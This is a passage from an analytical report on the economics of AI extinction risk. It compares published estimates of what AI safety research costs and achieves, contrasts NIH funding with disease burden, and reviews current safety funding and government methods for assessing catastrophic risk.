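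p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The result depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which is within the usual range of estimates from people's behaviour. At that value, great wealth adds little to welfare, so it cannot make up for much risk of losing everything. They warn that nobody knows whether a measure of people's attitude to their own consumption also describes how humanity should treat extinction risk.

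Growiec and Prettner calculate that even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption in that future grows at 30% a year and would make up the loss in about seven years. The figure is also a poor guide to a research budget today, because the payment comes out of wealth that AI has yet to create and removes the risk completely. They do not model how spending affects the risk, so their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety also depends on assuming that more money would buy a useful amount of safety.

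### What safety is worth and what it costs

A programme that looks worthwhile at a high value of life may still be a poor use of money. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper, objects that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL). A government spending its citizens' money on their own safety may reasonably use the VSL, but a foundation that could fund malaria nets instead should use the lower figure.

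NunoSempere makes a similar point about headphones. A pair might be worth $6,000 to someone whose work depends on it, but nobody should pay that much when an excellent pair costs under $500. Funders likewise need to know the cheapest available way to reduce the risk. Several of the prices that circulate among them, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy's $20 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, are valuations of a reduction and provide no evidence about its cost.

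### Estimates for AI safety work itself

NunoSempere estimates the cost of reducing risk by treating the whole AI safety field as one project. The estimate combines the risk the field has removed so far (0.01 to 2 percentage points), the number of people in it (300 to 10,000), the yearly cost per person ($70,000 to $150,000), and the average time they have worked (3 to 7 years). Removing 0.01 percentage points of risk is estimated to cost $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the field might be smaller and its effect larger.

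That whole range is below the $5 billion limit. The first input determines the answer, though, and NunoSempere chose its bounds by judgement, reasoning that the effect must be more than negligible but definitely below 5%. The estimate is also an average over past work, so it supports funding another researcher only if they will be about as useful as the existing ones.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, uses a rule that does give a marginal effect. Each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the remaining risk by 5%. If the field has spent S and a funder adds X, the relative cut is:

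1 − 0.95^d, where d = log₂[(S + X) / S]

The 5% comes from an online forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%. Hazem, a first-year university student, says nobody has measured it. Hazem has also corrected two forecasts wrongly attributed to the group Samotsvety and warns that other numbers may be wrong. The rule is still useful for working out what a given belief about research implies.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model in 2023 that compares work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. It measures an intervention's effect as a share of the yearly risk and assumes that the effect lasts a few decades. NunoSempere quotes default settings under which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 percentage points. That conversion is wrong, because removing 0.01 percentage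 points would cost $133 million to $333 million if the 0.6% meant percentage points, or $4.4 billion to $11 billion if it meant a relative cut in a 3% risk.

The table puts these estimates on the same scale.

| Estimate | What the money pays for | Cost of removing 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere | AI safety research so far | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Hazem's rule, 3% risk | The next $1 billion, if the field has spent $2 billion | $110 million |
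| Hazem's rule, 0.38% risk | The same | $890 million |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults, 3% risk | A very large project | $4.4 billion to $11 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | Measures against AI, pandemics and nuclear war | $8 billion to $40 billion |
| Jones's central case | 1% of American GDP for ten years | $840 billion |

The highest cost is more than 400,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because Jones considers budgets far larger than the present field could absorb, but most of it comes from different guesses about the same unmeasured quantity. People close to the field give the most favourable estimates, which may be because they know the work better or because they overrate it.

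### Diminishing returns and work that would have happened anyway

Hazem estimates the field's total at about 15,000 researcher-years. At NunoSempere's cost per person, that is $1 billion to $2.3 billion. The next table shows the effect of another $1 billion under the 5% rule if past spending were $2 billion or much more. The last column multiplies that effect by 30%, Hazem's estimate of the share of a researcher's work that nobody else would have done.

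| Already spent | Relative cut from another $1 billion | Cut after allowing for work that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.07% | 0.02% |

With $2 billion already spent, the extra money clears the superforecasters' break-even of 0.5% even in the last column. At $10 billion it clears only the experts' 0.06%, and at $100 billion it clears neither. An estimate made when the field was small can therefore be out of date within a few years. Rethink Priorities' newer model, published in May 2026, allows for this by estimating how cost-effective each charitable fund is now and how fast that declines as the fund grows. Its estimates of that decline come from internal assessments, outside experts and the fund managers, who may be optimistic about how much more money they could use well.

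The 30% is another guess. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow by 80% a year while the number of working researchers grows by only 25%. Hazem takes this as a sign that a new researcher is not fully replaceable, but it could also mean that many able people are competing for few posts. In that case an extra applicant adds little, but money for extra posts could add a lot. The share is probably lowest for research that AI companies need in order to sell their products, because they have a reason to pay for it themselves.

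### Results that arrive too late

Research helps only if it is finished before developers build the systems it is meant to make safe. Hazem considers a student who graduates in 2029 and assumes that AI able to match people at most mental work arrives around 2033. The student would have 3.6 working years before then. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so Hazem counts the first two years at 30% of an average researcher's output and the next two at 70%, for a total of 1.7 researcher-years. If such AI arrived in 2040 instead, the same career would yield about 7.3 researcher-years.

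Short timelines raise the yearly burden from AI but reduce how much of it a new research programme can remove. This reduction is larger for spending on training researchers than for spending on people who can start work now.

### Safety work that raises the risk

Some safety research could increase risk. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which brings in money for more powerful systems. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety research did harm in this way, and that researchers should have focused on theory with no immediate commercial use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, says that even useless work does damage if it distracts people or gives them false hope. NunoSempere notes that people worried about AI risk were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

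Nobody has measured this effect either, and the argument depends on whether faster progress is dangerous in itself. Research into how AI systems reach their answers may be safer to fund than research that improves the systems, though NunoSempere points out that any publicity about AI's dangers also draws attention to its power.

In each simulation of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, a project may succeed, do nothing or backfire. Another commenter on Hazem's post quotes the default settings for a small AI project as a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. These settings give a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. When the model also counts a long future, the average of 150,000 simulations can be positive on one run and negative on the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

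If a $1 billion programme has an effect, and is then 70% likely to cut the risk by 1% and 30% likely to raise it by 1%, the expected cut is 0.4%. For a funder who counts only people now alive, that is less than the cut needed to break even under the superforecasters' forecast, but well above the cut needed under the experts'. If a backfire did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success did good, the programme would raise the expected number of deaths, whatever its cost.

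## Moving from a burden ranking to a research budget

Published estimates of the cost of reducing AI risk by a given amount differ by a factor of more than 400,000. A funder might therefore prefer to set budgets from the burden figure alone, but whether that works depends on how the funder uses it.

The least demanding use of an expected-burden estimate is to decide which causes to review. A foundation might tell its staff to review any cause with an expected burden above 1 million DALYs a year. AI exceeds that threshold in both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision to review it. For this rule to work, the estimate only has to be roughly the right size, and an unnecessary review has to be a much smaller mistake than overlooking a large risk.

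A funder can also treat each cause's share of the burden as a benchmark for its share of the budget. A cause with 5% of the burden would get 5% of the money unless somebody gave a good reason for a different share. This approach assumes that another research dollar does about the same good per DALY of burden in every field, whatever other funders are doing. It also needs a much better estimate, because a burden figure eight times too high produces a budget eight times too large.

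Finally, the burden can be one input to a value-for-money estimate, like the biosecurity study's cost per life-year. A $100 million programme that removed 1% of a 20-million-DALY burden for one year would prevent 200,000 DALYs, at $500 each. If the burden were 160 million DALYs, the programme would need to remove only 0.125% to prevent as many. This calculation accounts for what the money achieves, but nobody has measured what share of the burden an AI safety programme removes.

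### How closely medical research follows burden

Funding by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, is a good test of whether funders follow burden in practice. Gross, Anderson and Powe published the first well-known comparison in 1999. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) reports that they compared 1996 NIH funding with deaths, years of life lost, DALYs, days in hospital, new cases and existing cases, and found that DALYs predicted funding best.

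Three later studies repeated the exercise. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) used 2006 funding. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) used 2019 funding and covered more diseases. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) covered 13 years between the mid-1990s and 2019. The table shows the percentage of the variation in funding that DALYs explain. At 100%, anyone who knew a disease's burden could predict its funding exactly.

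| Study | Conditions | Year of funding | Variation explained by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, Anderson and Powe | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 33% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 | 2019 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian, without HIV/AIDS | 26 | 1996 to 2019 | 13% on average |

(The 33% comes from a later paper, *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*.)

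The last two rows differ partly because the studies used different statistical methods. Ballreich and colleagues compared logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme cases. Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages, so one disease with a small burden and a huge budget can hide any pattern among the others. When they put HIV/AIDS back in, the average fell below 1% across all their measures of burden.

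Even the pattern that Ballreich and colleagues found is far from proportional. On their fitted line, a disease with twice the burden gets only about 46% more money. Individual diseases also lie a long way from the line. Dividing their funding figures by their DALYs for the United States gives:

| Disease | American DALYs, 2019 | NIH funding, 2019 | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 25,000 | $488 million | $19,500 |
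| HIV/AIDS | 415,000 | $3.04 billion | $7,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.03 million | $2.40 billion | $1,180 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.95 million | $1.44 billion | $161 |
| Stroke | 3.83 million | $350 million | $91 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 5.02 million | $112 million | $22 |

Tuberculosis tops this list because most of its victims live outside the United States. In the 1999 study, HIV/AIDS and dementia were already well funded for their burden, as were diabetes and breast cancer, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was already poorly funded. Funding also matches burden only loosely within a single branch of medicine. Among skin diseases, *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* reports a correlation of 0.32 between shares of DALYs and shares of funding in 2021–2022, so DALYs explained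 about 10% of the variation in funding. Melanoma received almost four times its proportional share.

The best predictor of a disease's research budget is its previous budget. Funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 funding, and once Ballreich and colleagues controlled for it, burden added no statistically significant explanatory power. Changes in burden and funding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Drug use disorders rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of American DALYs, but their funding grew by only 25%. Funding for dementia research more than quadrupled, while dementia's share of the burden barely changed.

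In 2016, Congress decided to spend much more on dementia research. Carter and Gevorkian report that the sudden increase overburdened NIH staff, and that some researchers added mentions of Alzheimer's to grant applications that had little to do with it. If a government raised AI safety spending very quickly, some researchers might relabel their work in the same way.

NIH officials have defended the loose match between disease burden and research funding. Wolinetz and Rockey argue in *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities* that some fields offer better prospects for progress, that rare diseases deserve research too, and that basic biology is not specific to any one disease. They add that present burden may not predict future burden, citing the harm Ebola might have done if it had not been contained. HIV research also helped produce treatments for hepatitis C, a benefit that is not counted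 in HIV's DALYs.

These are good reasons to depart from burden, but they do not explain why the departures hardly change. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the most promising diseases for research were the same in 2019 as 11 or even 23 years earlier. They point instead to patient groups that lobby Congress and to scientists who have built careers on one disease. Worldwide, the gap between research and burden has narrowed since 1999, but Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) describes the improvement as mostly accidental. So a funder who added AI to a burden table would be working in a system where burden has only a modest influence on funding.

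### A burden-proportional budget for AI

Suppose a government decided to fund AI safety at NIH's average rate anyway. In 2019, NIH had a budget of $39.4 billion, and Americans lost 111 million DALYs:

$39.4 billion / 111 million = $355 per DALY

This rate applies to American DALYs, so it should be multiplied by Americans' share of the burden from AI. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The low burden below uses superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38%), and the high burden uses AI experts' median forecast (3%).

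| | Low AI burden | High AI burden |
|---|---|---|
| World DALYs a year | 20 million | 160 million |
| Americans' share | 0.83 million | 6.6 million |
| Budget at $355 per American DALY | $290 million | $2.4 billion |
| Budget if $355 applied to the whole world's burden | $7.1 billion | $57 billion |

The last row shows the easy mistake of applying $355 per DALY to the whole world. At that rate, research on existing diseases and injuries would cost about $1 trillion a year, some 25 times NIH's budget. Dividing NIH's budget by the world's 2.80 billion DALYs instead gives $14 per DALY and almost the same AI budgets as the American calculation.

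The choice of comparison disease matters even more than the choice of forecaster. For the low burden, AI would get $18 million a year at the rate for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and $6.1 billion at the rate for HIV/AIDS. The average is also rough because NIH does not expressly budget by disease and can count one project towards several categories, as its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) explains.

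### What funders spend on AI safety now

The most detailed current figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, updated on 1 November. The bulletin's entries for 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

The 2026 total is probably higher than actual philanthropic spending on research. More than half of it is a $1 billion allocation by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to catastrophic risks in general. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and some pays for training, policy work and events.

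But the total leaves out governments and AI companies. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Company spending is harder to find. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

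If $1.85 billion is about right, it is six times the proportional budget for the low burden and about three-quarters of the budget for the high one. It would equal the proportional budget at a burden of about 130 million DALYs a year. But the comparison makes AI research look better funded relative to disease research than it is, because it sets the giving of 13 funders against NIH's spending per DALY alone. Other governments, charities and drug companies also pay for research on disease, so total research spending per DALY is higher than NIH's.

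### Why proportionality is a poor rule

Setting research budgets in proportion to burden leaves out how much the research can achieve. Suppose one cause has a burden of 100 million DALYs and another has 20 million, and that the next $10 million of research would remove 0.01% of the larger burden (10,000 DALYs) or 0.1% of the smaller (20,000 DALYs). A proportional rule would give the larger cause five times as much money, although the next dollar would do twice as much good in the smaller one. A better rule is to move money to the cause where the next dollar does more good, until it does equal good in both. Applying this rule to AI requires an estimate, even a poor one, of the marginal effect of safety research.

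The rule also fails when several funders follow it separately. Suppose the right total for AI safety were $2.4 billion a year and philanthropists already gave $1.85 billion. A government that looked only at the burden would add $2.4 billion, even though the gap was only $550 million. The gap would remain if every funder assumed that the others would fill it.

Other funders' plans can also change quickly. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes. A tenth of that would be twice the present total for AI safety. But the projection depends on the companies' share prices, so a market crash could wipe out the money without reducing the risk. A public funder that plans around these donations should have a fallback.

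### How governments assess extreme risks

Governments already have ways to assess rare disasters, and most do without a table of expected deaths. In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required federal officials to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, carried out the analysis at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. For each of six hazards they describe the worst consequences, the likelihood and the quality of the evidence. Four of the six show how much the entries vary:

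| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide | Once in 100,000 years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in 15,000 years | Clear signs of past eruptions, but incomplete records |

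They give frequencies for risks with a record of past natural events. For AI and nuclear war, they stress that the likelihood depends on human decisions, which can change. They recommend that governments make detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it is weak, and choose flexible strategies where the uncertainty will remain.

The assessment also covers what can be done about each risk, which burden tables omit. It finds no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, but lists several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. It lists no ways to recover from an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what form one would take. This information helps officials decide what kind of work to fund, but not how to divide a fixed sum between AI and nuclear war. Any division they choose will imply some view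 of the probabilities.

For national risk registers, such as the British government's, officials instead write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard, meaning a severe but plausible version of the event that excludes the most extreme possibilities. They then score its likelihood and impact and place it on a grid. Emergency planners need a scenario because they must decide how many hospital beds or generators to prepare, and an average over many quiet years and one terrible one would not help them.

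However, the method discards too much information for ranking catastrophes. A register that excluded pandemics rarer than one in 200 years would miss about 40% of the expected deaths in the model by Madhav and colleagues. The highest impact score is also usually open-ended, so a disaster that killed thousands of people could get the same score as one that killed everyone.

The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh measures the loss in welfare instead of deaths. In the 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the value of the future is:

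W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) S dt

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E means the average over possible futures. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Leigh uses the formula to show that extinction differs from other disasters in kind as well as size. Consumption falls in an ordinary disaster and later recovers, whereas extinction sets S to 0 and removes every later term.

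Leigh relies mainly on Jones's model to turn the loss into a budget, and that model seems to undercount the cost of the spending. Leigh's own contribution is to explain why governments would spend too little even if they accepted the numbers. Future people cannot vote, and each country can hope that others will pay. Companies earn more from powerful technology than from safeguards that also protect their rivals. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. The annual chance of a house fire, about one in 300, is known well enough to plan a fire service, but there is no such record for extinction. These arguments suggest that ordinary politics will set too small a budget, but they don't show how much too small.

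### A checklist for a submitted estimate

A funder who receives an expected-burden estimate for AI, or for any other catastrophe, can check it with eight questions:

- Which outcome does the probability cover, and what average death toll does the estimate assume for it?
- What are the start and end dates of the forecast, and has the analyst converted it correctly to an annual risk?
- Is the probability a mean or a median, and how much of a mean comes from the few highest answers?
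- Is the result in deaths, years of life lost, DALYs or dollars, and which harms does that unit leave out?
- What discount rate does the estimate use, and do the other causes in the comparison use the same one?
- Does it count only people now alive? If it includes future people, are they on a separate line?
- Does the probability come from counted events, a model or expert opinion, and does the table label it that way?
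- How much of the risk would the proposed spending remove, in percentage points, and what evidence supports that figure?
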